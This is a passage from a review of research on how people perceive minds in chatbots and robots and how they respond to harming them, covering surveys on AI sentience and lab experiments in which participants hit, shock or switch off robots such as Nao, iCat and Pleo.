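The experiment ranks features, but it doesn't show how much people care, because participants had to choose one being even if they thought that harming either was trivial. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues are better evidence of how much people care. Participants read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion, which felt either intense pleasure or nothing when a cool breeze came in. Describing Corion as able to feel raised its score for perceived mind by 2.14 standard deviations, a very large effect,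 but raised agreement that fairness applies to AI by only 0.26. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, the description accounted for about half of the variation in perceived mind and 2% of the variation in moral concern. Part of this gap probably arose because the questions about mind concerned Corion, while those about morality concerned robots and AI in general. Even so, the results suggest that designers could make a machine seem much more sentient without making people much more concerned about machines.

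### Cues in text-only systems

A text-only chatbot has no body, so people have to judge whether it has a mind mostly from its wording. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Madeline Reinecke argues that this may be enough. She points out that babies who can't yet speak already treat communication as a sign of an agent, and often rely on it more readily than on resemblance to familiar agents. If she is right, fluent language should raise perceived agency whatever the chatbot talks about. Perceived experience might depend more on the content.

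Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious an AI seemed in each of 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot from 2024. The participants knew that an AI had written the passages. The researchers scored each passage on eight features and fitted a separate statistical model to each person's ratings. The features reliably predicted the ratings of 82 people. Of these 82, 39 found the AI more conscious when it reflected on its own inner states, and 35 did when it expressed emotions of its own. Displays of knowledge made it seem less conscious to 39 of the 82.

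People's responses varied a good deal, however. Fluent writing made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another, so a cue that works on average may do nothing for a particular user. The passages also came from real conversations rather than controlled rewrites of the same text, so some other feature of the emotional passages could explain their effect. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the field, reports that direct research on what makes AI seem conscious is sparse.

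Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth made a chatbot seem more humanlike, and so did cognitive empathy, which means understanding what the user feels. Competence made people trust the chatbot more but did not make it seem more humanlike. These effects were stronger in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Together with the Korean results, this suggests that knowledge does little to make a chatbot seem like someone, and that talking about feelings, its own or the user's, does much more.

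The evidence on names, voices and first-person speech is less clear, partly because experimenters often change several cues at once. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), one chatbot was named "Jamie" and had a human silhouette as its picture, while the other was named "AI-Bot-002" and had a picture of a robot. Any difference in how people responded to them could come from the name or the picture. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a similar problem with voice. ChatGPT was instructed to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's in the engaging voice, and to be formal and keep emotions in check in the neutral voice, so the two versions differed in what they said as well as in how they sounded. Reinecke thinks that a chatbot's use of "I" also affects how far people anthropomorphise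 it, but she does not report the size of the effect.

A chatbot can also have a backstory, as the toy robot Frank did. *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine humanlike cues to look for in chatbot replies, including desires, emotions, claims to a relationship with the user, and references to a personal history, such as childhood memories. But a backstory may affect users less than what they already believe about the product. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), videos totaling less than five minutes changed how people thought of language models before any new conversation took place.

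A chatbot that remembers its user can seem to have a relationship with them, but repeated contact may be enough to make people feel close to it. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effects of personalisation by following people over several sessions with chatbots. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, and closeness grew in every version of the experiment. Feeling close to a chatbot is also different from believing it can feel.

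Conversation alone does not seem to persuade many people that a chatbot can feel. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, participants talked for 15 minutes with Jackie, a Replika companion, after reading either that its warm personality had no mind or emotion behind it or that it came from a "deep mind and emotion". Afterwards their average ratings were 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. They had given AI in general 2.31 for experience before the conversation, so talking to a product designed for companionship left them about as sceptical as before. Reinecke cites an earlier survey in which reading ChatGPT transcripts did increase anthropomorphism, especially among frequent users. Fluent conversation may have been more impressive when it was new.

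### Which treatments people find acceptable

Asking about particular acts avoids some of the vagueness of asking about moral concern. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI. The list included 20 ways of treating the AI itself, and people rated them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

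| Treatment | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| Apologising to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| Deleting a companion that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Overloading a personal AI to see whether it breaks | 3.16 |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 |
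| Forcing a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 |

People found it much more acceptable to delete a companion that begs to live than to insult Siri every day. This order makes more sense if they were judging the user than if they were thinking only of the machine's interests. Deleting software can serve a purpose, but hardly anyone thought insulting a voice assistant benefited anybody. The question about rudeness also described a habit ("consistently", "during daily interactions"), whereas deleting a companion happens once. Many respondents may share Sparrow's view that abuse reveals something bad about the abuser, or Kant's view that it makes them worse.

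The survey can't confirm this, because participants could describe each act only as risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or reducing accountability, not as "cruel" or "bad for the person who does it". It also didn't include a version of the companion that accepts deletion quietly, so it can't show whether the plea made people more reluctant. Each participant rated only 12 items, so only about 70 people rated each treatment.

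### How many people think chatbots are conscious

The share of people who attribute sentience or some consciousness to current AI systems ranges from about a sixth to about three-quarters across surveys, depending largely on the question. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient. The institute's latest survey, in November 2026, included 1,344 adults. In a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, 67% of Americans attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. That survey included 300 people, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found a similar share, 74%, among 1,736 people in Poland.

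The Polish survey used a scale from 1 to 100 and counted anyone who attributed at least minimal consciousness. Someone who answers 5 may only mean that they can't rule consciousness out, and would probably answer no to a yes-or-no question. People may also mean different things by "conscious". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied the mental states that people express when they call a chatbot conscious. The lower figure is probably the better guide to firm belief when asking whether abusing a chatbot involves overriding pity, though neither figure measures pity.

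The American surveys also show that concern can fall while belief in sentience barely changes. The share of people who think some current AI is sentient was 18% in 2021 and almost the same in 2026. Over the same period, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) adds that only 37% would include sentient AIs in humanity's "moral circle", and that the share who expect them to harm people rose from 69% to 82%. This fits the suggestion that people withhold concern from machines they find threatening, although much else changed in those five years.

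People may also now picture something different when they answer. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Someone thinking of a customer-service chatbot might give a harsher answer than someone thinking of Jennie.

### Stated concern, conduct and habit

None of these surveys involved observing how people treat machines. Ladak, Harris and Anthis acknowledge that their experiment tested hypothetical preferences, and they compare it with research on privacy, which people say they value but often give up online. They suggest that humanlike bodies and considerate behaviour could reduce the abuse of machines, but they also cite research linking human likeness with more abuse. Many users admit to swearing at chatbots, and some of them may also condemn insulting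 a voice assistant when surveyed.

A habit is even harder to detect with a questionnaire. The American surveys recruited new people each time, so they show how the public's answers changed but not how any one person's concern changed with use. *Tailored to you* questioned the same people repeatedly, but it studied ordinary conversations, not mistreatment. To learn whether someone's concern fades as they keep shouting at a voice assistant, researchers would have to record the shouting and question the same person over months.

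## Experiments in which people are asked to harm or switch off a robot

Laboratory experiments can show what people do to a robot as well as what they say about it. In most of them, an experimenter tells a participant to strike a robot or switch it off and measures how long the participant hesitates. Almost everyone complies if the experimenter insists, so researchers learn more from the delay than from whether participants comply. Researchers usually take a longer delay to mean that the participant pities the robot or sees it as partly alive. Even if they are right, the delay doesn't show whether harming the robot changes the participant's character.

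### Intelligence and agreeableness

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, tested whether people are slower to switch off a robot that has been clever and pleasant. Participants teamed up for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot whose face can look happy, surprised, angry or sad, to play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The robot suggested good moves to some participants and poor moves to others. It also either politely asked to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, permanently erasing its memory and personality. As they turned the dial to do so, the robot begged to stay on and its speech slowed down.

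All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. On average they took 34.5 seconds if it had been both intelligent and agreeable, 17.7 if it had been only agreeable, 15.3 if it had been only intelligent, and 11.8 if it had been neither. Turning the dial took less than two seconds, so nearly all of this time passed before they began to turn it. Both qualities had statistically significant effects, though the result for intelligence was borderline (p = 0.048). But each group had only 8 or 11 people, and times in the slowest group varied so much (a standard deviation of 23 seconds) that a few very reluctant participants could account for much of the difference.

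Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the clever, agreeable robot seemed more alive, but they did not ask participants whether it did. Participants may also have been returning a favour, since the clever robot had helped them with the game. The researchers argue that sparing the robot would only count as a favour if switching it off seemed bad for it, which implies that it seemed alive to some degree. That may be so, but people are also reluctant to throw away a tool that has served them well.

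*To kill a mockingbird robot*, by Bartneck, Mubin and Al Mahmud, went further and called killing a robot the ultimate test of how lifelike it is. In the experiment, also reported in Bartneck and Hu's *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), 25 design students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a torch. The robots differed only in their light sensors, which the researchers set so that some robots followed the light easily and others kept veering to one side. A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and said that the robot had to die so that it could not pass on its genes.

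The students hit the "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones, but the number of blows is a poor measure of mercy. Some students struck once and hard, perhaps to spare the robot suffering, and others started gently and hit harder each time, perhaps to avoid unnecessary damage. The number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into, and the level of damage did not differ significantly between smart and stupid robots. Bartneck and Hu had planned to measure hesitation too, but a camera fault left most of the recordings without sound. They also concede that a smart robot may simply have looked more expensive.

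Several students said that they felt bad about it, and one called the robot "innocent". Yet in the few usable recordings, almost all of them giggled or laughed as they hammered. Bartneck and Hu compare this to the nervous laughter of participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed that they were giving another person electric shocks. They are probably right, but the number of blows doesn't show whether a student was uncomfortable or enjoying it. That difference matters a good deal for character, since Aristotle and Sparrow both judge a person partly by what gives them pleasure.

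### Movement and backstory

Darling and colleagues divided the 101 participants in their mallet experiment into six groups. About half watched the Hexbug scuttle around, and the others watched one that stayed still. Some participants then read the story about Frank, some read a different story and some read nothing. In the different story, the robot had no name or personality and was just "this object", which had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since.

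People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average after reading about Frank, 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless object and 3.5 seconds after reading nothing. The difference between the two stories was not significant, so a history may be enough to make people hesitate longer, even without a name. Across all the robots, the evidence that either story mattered is fairly weak. The results were only just significant on the one-tailed tests the researchers used, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant on two-tailed tests.

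The clearest effect appeared among people whose robot had not moved:

| Robot | Average hesitation with a story (seconds) | Average hesitation without a story (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still | 6.45 | 2.58 |
| Moving | 5.05 | 4.44 |

A story about the robot more than doubled people's hesitation when the robot was still, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the robot moved, the story made no significant difference. The researchers had expected movement to make people hesitate, but it had no significant effect overall. They suggest that some participants disliked anything that moved like a cockroach, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people after a story about a playful character. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a second lifelike feature will double the effect.

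After the mallet task, participants filled in a questionnaire about their empathy. Those who scored above the median on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, had hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. Hesitation did not differ significantly with participants' tendency to get absorbed in the lives of fictional characters. This is weak evidence against the view that people treat a robot only as a character in a story, though the backstory was itself fiction.

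The empathy scores also help to show whether people hesitated out of pity or out of worry about damaging property. Among participants with still robots, empathic concern correlated with hesitation at 0.37 if they had read a story and at −0.12 if they had not. If considerate people had hesitated because they didn't want to break the lab's property, they should have hesitated over a robot without a story too. The Hexbug was also cheap enough that the researchers gave every participant one as a reward.

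Participants' empathy predated the experiment, so this result shows that people's character affects how they treat a robot, but gives no evidence that treating a robot badly changes their character. It does fit Darling's suggestion that cruelty to a robot could be a warning sign, although hesitating to hit a toy when a researcher asks is very different from being kind at home.

The idea for the experiment came from a workshop that Darling described in Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*. She gave people Pleos, cat-sized baby dinosaur robots, which have expressive eyes and cry when held upside down. After the participants had named the robots and played with them, she asked them to torture and kill the robots. The participants refused even to hit them, and the organisers more or less had to force people to destroy any. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled result,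 and the Pleos combined movement, eyes, cries, a name and a period of play, so nobody can say which of these made people refuse. The participants could also see each other, and it is easier to refuse when someone else has. Darling chose the Hexbug for the later experiment partly because it isn't cute, reasoning that an effect would mean more with something that looks like a cockroach.

### Pleading

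The iCat begged in every version of its experiment, so the results could not show whether begging made a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, varied whether the robot pleaded. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming, for example, to have eaten a pizza as big as it was. With the others, it was polite but kept to the task. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. To about half of them, Nao responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

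Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Those who switched it off took an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not. Timing started only when the robot had finished speaking, so the difference doesn't include time spent listening. The averages exclude the people who left the robot on, who may have been the most reluctant to switch it off.

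Nao's friendly chatter did not significantly affect whether people switched it off, and its effect on how long they took was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People took longest, 14.4 seconds, when a previously businesslike robot begged to stay on, and only 6.2 seconds when the chatty robot begged. People liked the chatty robot more, so they should have taken longer to switch it off if the delay measured pity alone. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot, so part of the delay was probably surprise. People who liked the robot more tended to feel more stress after the decision, which may be a better sign of pity than the delay.

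Some people took longer to switch Nao off when it pleaded with them not to, but people with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about as long either way. If they are also the people most inclined to mistreat robots, pleading may have the least effect on the people designers most need to deter.

Some of the people who left Nao on felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. Having a choice probably mattered a great deal. The iCat's users were told to switch it off, and all of them did, despite its pleas and the threat to its memory, whereas almost a third of those who heard Nao's plea left it on. However, the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of having a choice.

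*Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes an experiment in which Briggs and Scheutz had people order a Nao robot to knock over a tower it had just built with some effort. People were less likely to insist if the robot protested emotionally than if it said nothing. No one was hurting the robot or switching it off, so protests seem to affect more than people's reluctance to "kill" a robot.

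### Signs of pain

Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes tests in which Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher there, and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. Sometimes the robot did nothing, and sometimes it made pitiful sounds or gave other signs of pain. People felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed, and they were less willing to shake it again.

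In one test, the longer participants shook a robot, the less of a boring task they had to do. Most people had no problem with shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. This is more informative than a delay in harming or switching off a robot, because people gave something up to avoid hurting it and no experimenter was telling them to hurt it. The university's announcement gives no sample sizes or averages, so it is hard to judge how much boredom people would put up with. People might also have avoided shaking the robot because the sounds were unpleasant to hear. Testing a robot that made an equally unpleasant noise without seeming to suffer would help to rule this out, although the guilt that people reported suggests that annoyance isn't the whole explanation.

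Signs of pain had much less effect in the other experiment that Bartneck and Hu report, which copied one of Milgram's. Twenty students and university employees taught a robot pairs of words and gave it an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts every time. The robot shook its arms more and more violently, begged them to stop and said the shocks were hurting it. All twenty went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of participants in Milgram's version with a human "victim" in the same room. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but when any of them wanted to stop, the experimenter, who stayed in the room, urged them to continue, and they always did.

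These results are compatible with Wieringa's. Her participants could avoid hurting the robot by accepting some boredom, while Bartneck and Hu's had to defy someone in authority. Signs of pain may therefore affect people's free choices more than their obedience to orders. But Bartneck and Hu did not test a silent robot for comparison, so the robot's complaints may have made people more reluctant without making any of them stop.

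Wieringa's results support the idea that a cry reduces how often people hurt a robot, but they don't show how the cry affects people who hurt the robot anyway. Most of her participants thought that robots should react realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence isn't acceptable. That signal could keep people from forming a habit of mistreatment, but only if they take notice of it.

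### Perceived mind

If a robot's features affect how people treat it by making it seem to have a mind, then directly changing how much mind people perceive in it should also change how they treat it. The evidence for this is mixed. Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, measured how aggressively people spoke to robots on a screen. The less mind participants attributed to a robot, the more they verbally abused it. A robot's human likeness did not in itself predict abuse. This suggests that looking human does little to protect a robot unless it also leads people to see a mind in it.

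This was a correlation, though, and the causation could run in either direction. Keijsers and colleagues point out that people who are about to hurt another person tend to see the victim as slightly less able to think and feel, which lets them do it without thinking badly of themselves. Someone who enjoys insulting a robot might likewise decide that it can't think or feel. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* discusses an opposite effect, the "harm-made mind", in which people see more mind in something because someone has harmed it. Ratings of a robot's mind made after abuse may therefore partly result from the abuse.

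Keijsers and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding at random what to tell people about a robot's mind. In an online experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for instance by verbally abusing it or switching it off after it had asked to stay on. Some read that the robot had its own personality and got upset when people mistreated it, while others read that it was only programmed to appear that way. The first group condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 compared with 2.96 on a seven-point scale).

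The second experiment used a real robot, a palm-sized companion called Vector, and 67 participants. After reading a similar description, they spent ten minutes trying out commands and actions, which included calling Vector a bad robot, lifting it into the air and shaking it upside down. Those who had read that it had a mind again condemned mistreatment more (3.98 compared with 3.57 out of 5). The researchers also gave participants a chance to humiliate Vector by having them choose one of four reviews, two of them condescending, to display beside it at the laboratory's open day. Reading that Vector had a mind made no significant difference to how many people chose a condescending review. Surprisingly, the people who chose one condemned mistreating Vector more than the others did.

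This seems to contradict the earlier finding that people abuse robots less when they see more mind in them. Part of the explanation may be that the earlier study compared people who differed in how much mind they saw, and such people probably differ in other ways too, including how much they enjoy insulting things. Telling people that a robot has feelings does not change how much they enjoy insulting things, and it may not change their view of the robot much either. In a pilot study, the description raised ratings of the robot's mental capacities from 1.90 to 2.64 out of 5, so people who read that it had a mind remained doubtful on average.

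Another reason, Keijsers and colleagues suggest, is that bullying requires a victim who can feel bullied. Perceiving a mind in a robot could therefore give most people a reason to hold back but make the robot a more attractive target for a few, and the two effects might cancel out. People may also think it wrong to hurt a robot but see no harm in belittling it, just as many owners see no harm in belittling pets they would never hit.

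The weakest part of the study is probably the measure of humiliation. One of the condescending reviews called Vector "not the brightest" but also called it adorable and expressed love for it. People in a pilot study gave this review an average rating of 3.15 on a scale from 1 (very condescending) to 5 (not condescending at all), so they did not find it clearly condescending. Someone who had grown fond of Vector could easily have chosen it as affectionate teasing, which would explain why people who chose condescending reviews were also more protective of the robot. A yes-or-no choice by 67 people could also miss a moderate effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that telling people a robot has a mind makes them condemn abuse more, but only weak evidence that telling them this fails to reduce abuse.

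### What hesitation measures

To find out why people hesitate, Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked them. Participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which performed some movements and helped them to make a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet, said that the robot would break in a way that was easy to repair, and told them to hit it hard on the head. She stopped them once they had stood up to do it. Three people refused. Riddoch and Cross analysed interviews with 65 participants, who could mention several thoughts and feelings:

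| What participants mentioned | Number of people (of 65) |
| --- | --- |
| Pepper seemed a social presence, or seemed to have a gender, emotions or pain | 33 |
| They needed time to take in the instruction or the sudden change of task | 30 |
| They worried about the cost of the robot | 25 |
| Hitting it seemed wasteful or unnecessary | 19 |
| The mallet surprised them or seemed fake | 18 |
| They felt a connection to Pepper | 16 |
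| They feared that Pepper might react | 13 |
| They were planning how to do the most damage | 7 |
| They wondered whether the instruction was a joke | 6 |

Two people can hesitate equally long before hitting Pepper, one because they feel sorry for it and the other because they are working out how to break it beyond repair. People who obey quickly may also be reluctant. Forty-four participants got up without protest, but 37 said they had not wanted to hit the robot and went along because they thought the experiment required it. One said they would have refused if asked to hit the experimenter's own robot at her home. Many were relieved when the experimenter stopped them.

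Interviews can also be unreliable, because people who have just agreed to hit a friendly robot have a reason to say they didn't want to, and they may not know why they paused. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly half of them made up the need for time to think.

Riddoch and Cross also looked for the link with empathy that Darling and colleagues had found. The ten people who spoke of a bond or friendship with Pepper did not score significantly higher on an empathy questionnaire than the other participants. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Hexbug correlation, although ten people are too few to show much, and feeling a bond with a robot is not the same as hesitating to hit it.

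Giving people a choice can rule out some of these explanations, because a choice is easier to interpret than a delay. Someone may hesitate only because they need time to understand an instruction, but the people who left Nao on had made a decision. That choice was still not entirely free of authority. When the researchers asked participants whether the invitation to switch Nao off had felt like a request or a free choice, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Wieringa's boring task seems the best of the measures so far, since it gives people a real alternative, though a tedious one.

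### Repeated acts in a single session

Most of these experiments ended after a single act, so they cannot show desensitisation or moral habituation. People are also likely to be most surprised and confused the first time, so how long they delay then may be a poor guide to what they would do the twentieth time.

The shock experiment involved repetition, since reaching 450 volts in steps of 15 takes thirty shocks if the first is 15 volts. But Bartneck and Hu recorded only the final voltage, not whether participants became quicker or less troubled along the way. The students with hammers often hit their robots several times, but nobody measured whether the later blows came more easily. Wieringa found that people were less willing to shake a robot again after it had cried out, which suggests that they were not becoming desensitised, at least over two attempts. Over months, people might become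 more willing as they learn that shaking the robot never harms it.

Bringing people back every week would help, but shorter delays would be hard to interpret. If people took eight seconds to hit a crying robot in the first session and two in the tenth, their pity might have weakened, or they might just have got used to the mallet and the instructions. A comparison group with a silent robot, as in the design described earlier, would help separate these explanations. Riddoch and Cross call for studies over time to find out whether attachment to a robot lasts or develops later. Such studies matter here because people who have owned a robot for months may respond to it very differently from strangers who have just met it.

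Fading pity for the robot would still not be a carry-over effect on how participants treat people. The researchers could easily have tested for a short-lived effect of that kind, for example by having someone drop a pile of papers in the corridor as participants left and recording who stopped to help.

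## Experiments in which people watch robots being harmed

Participants who hesitate to hit a robot may be thinking about the experimenter's orders or the robot's price. Onlookers have no orders to obey, so their distress is easier to interpret as pity, although watching gives them no practice in hurting anything.

Harming someone and watching someone be harmed also seem to affect the body differently. In *Simulating murder*, participants carried out pretend attacks they knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched pretend attacks or did something equally strenuous but innocent. The targets were people, not robots. Still, the result suggests that people's reluctance to do harm involves more than pity for the victim, and repeated cruelty might weaken that reluctance even if they still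 felt pity. Studies of onlookers would not detect this, because they measure only responses to what happens to the victim.

### A tortured dinosaur

The best-known experiments of this kind used Pleo, the baby dinosaur robot that Darling's workshop participants refused to hit. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed each participant one video of a person treating Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. Some participants had played with the robot for ten minutes beforehand, and the others had never seen it. Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that the study had 40 volunteers, and that Pleo purred and babbled when the person was affectionate but cried and made choking noises during the abuse.

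The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with strong emotion. Participants were more aroused during the torture video, reported more negative feelings after it and expressed concern for the robot. Skin conductance alone could not show that they felt pity, because the sound of choking is unpleasant regardless of who makes it. Their stated concern for Pleo is better evidence of pity, although people who have just watched a cute robot being tortured may feel obliged to express it.

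Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference, and longer contact doesn't seem to have mattered either. In *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019), 26 people had brain scans before and after taking a social robot home for a week, which had no discernible effect on their empathy for the robot. This is some evidence against the idea that people pity a robot more as they get to know it, though a week is short compared with the years that people keep pets.

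In a follow-up study, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues (*Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI*, 2014) scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Their brains responded similarly to affection toward the human and toward the robot. Violence toward the human produced a stronger response than violence toward the robot, including in the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion.

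The scans included only 14 people, so they could easily have missed a difference in how people responded to affection. The violent scenes may also not have been equally shocking. According to Popular Science's *Humans Can Feel Empathy Toward Robots* (2013), one showed an attacker suffocating a woman with a plastic bag. Pleo also resembles an animal, so viewers might have cared less about it partly because it wasn't human, not only because it was a machine.

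Comparing a robot with a real animal helps separate these explanations. *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026) summarises later experiments in which people watched someone mistreat a cat, several kinds of robot, a smartphone or a Rubik's cube. Participants felt most empathy for the cat, a moderate amount for humanlike and animal-like robots, and little or none for machine-like robots and objects. So people seem to pity a victim less because it is a machine, even when it looks like an animal.

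### Knives and needles

Pleo cries out when someone hurts it, so the videos can't show whether people would respond to the injury alone. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) used photographs of hands, with no cries or facial expressions. Fifteen students looked at human and robot hands, some with a knife cutting a finger and others with the knife a short distance away. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity in the fraction of a second after each photograph appeared.

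Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the response was larger if the knife was cutting the finger, whether the hand was human or robotic. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, cutting significantly increased the response only for human hands. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective, so empathy for it starts more weakly. The evidence for this early difference is limited, because a significant effect for human hands and a non-significant one for robotic hands do not establish that the two effects differ, and the direct test of the difference fell short of significance (p = 0.079).

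The later response is also weaker evidence of empathy than it seems. The robot's hand had the same basic shape as a human hand and was photographed from a first-person view, so participants may have imagined the knife cutting their own fingers. Or they may have responded to the sight of a blade damaging something. Suzuki and colleagues propose testing a robot hand without fingers. A picture of a knife cutting a glove would also be useful.

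In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of ten people and ten robots so that a needle pierced each face, and showed 39 students the original and edited versions. A cap that shines near-infrared light through the forehead estimated activity in the front of the brain. Activity did not differ significantly between human and robot faces, or between faces with and without a needle. If the method couldn't detect a response to a needle in a human face, the lack of a difference between humans and robots is no evidence that people empathise with both equally.

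The students' ratings are more informative. They rated the human faces as feeling more pain than the robot faces overall, but the needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for both. So people can recognise an injury to a robot as looking painful about as readily as an injury to a person. Asking how much pain a face is feeling does not measure whether they care as much.

Chin and colleagues also found that the needle had a larger effect on brain activity in students who tend to become anxious when other people are distressed. They found this for both human and robot faces, but at only one of the 20 places they measured. They found no such link with students' compassion for others, and Suzuki and colleagues found no significant correlation between brain responses and questionnaire scores for empathy. The connection Darling and colleagues found between compassion and hesitating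 to hit a Hexbug is therefore not a general pattern. Anxiety and compassion may also lead to different conduct, because an anxious onlooker can get relief by looking away.

### Human likeness and physical presence

*How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots* (Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which people watched humans mistreat different robots and felt more empathy for the humanlike robots than for the mechanical ones. A web version with 120 people and four robots gave the same result. In that version, people's general capacity for empathy did not predict how much empathy they felt for the robots.

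Researchers measured empathy by asking people how sorry they felt for the "protagonist". Tolj and colleagues, following another researcher's criticism, point out that feeling sorry for someone is sympathy, whereas empathy means sharing their feelings. The distinction matters less than usual here because the Kantian argument depends only on pity.

Outside the laboratory, the robot's form seems to matter less. Tolj and colleagues analysed 103,413 YouTube comments on 13 videos of people abusing humanoid robots, animal-like robots and cart-shaped delivery robots. They used six computer models to label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. The tone of the comments was almost unrelated to the type of robot. The association ranged from 0.032 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), depending on which models had to agree on the label.

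Many commenters wrote "poor robot" or asked people to stop the bullying. Some sympathized with Austin, a delivery robot that was essentially a box on wheels. The phrase "poor Austin" appeared 224 times in the comments on which all six models agreed. Austin had a human name, and some of the delivery robots had LED eyes. Like the backstories in the Hexbug experiment, these details suggest that a few cues can make people sympathize with a machine that looks nothing like a person.

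But the comparison was poorly controlled. The humanoid videos included both a robotics company's demonstration and an internet celebrity kicking a robot for fun. Three of the models were instructed to label as negative both expressions of pity and comments about robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge, so a viewer who feared robots could get the same label as one who felt sorry for them. Commenters also tend to copy the tone of earlier comments, so the expressions of sympathy are not all independent reactions.

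A robot's appearance may affect pity and perceived mind differently. Tolj and colleagues describe a study by Küster and colleagues, *I saw it on YouTube*, in which viewers attributed more experience, agency and consciousness to an animal-like robot that opened a door than to a humanoid robot, but thought the humanoid deserved more compassion. This fits poorly with the surveys described earlier, which found that concern for machines rises with perceived experience. Viewers may have felt more compassion for the humanoid because it looked like a victim, while the door-opening robot looked clever.

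All these viewers saw the robots on a screen. Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* explains that researchers often prefer simulated robots because real ones fall over, break easily and cost around $10,000 even at the cheaper end. It also reports that people empathise more with a physical robot than with a simulated one, so screen experiments may underestimate what people would feel in the same room as the robot. The gap is probably smaller for films of real robots than for simulations, because people who watched the Pleo video knew that somebody had really handled the toy that way.

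### The uncanny valley

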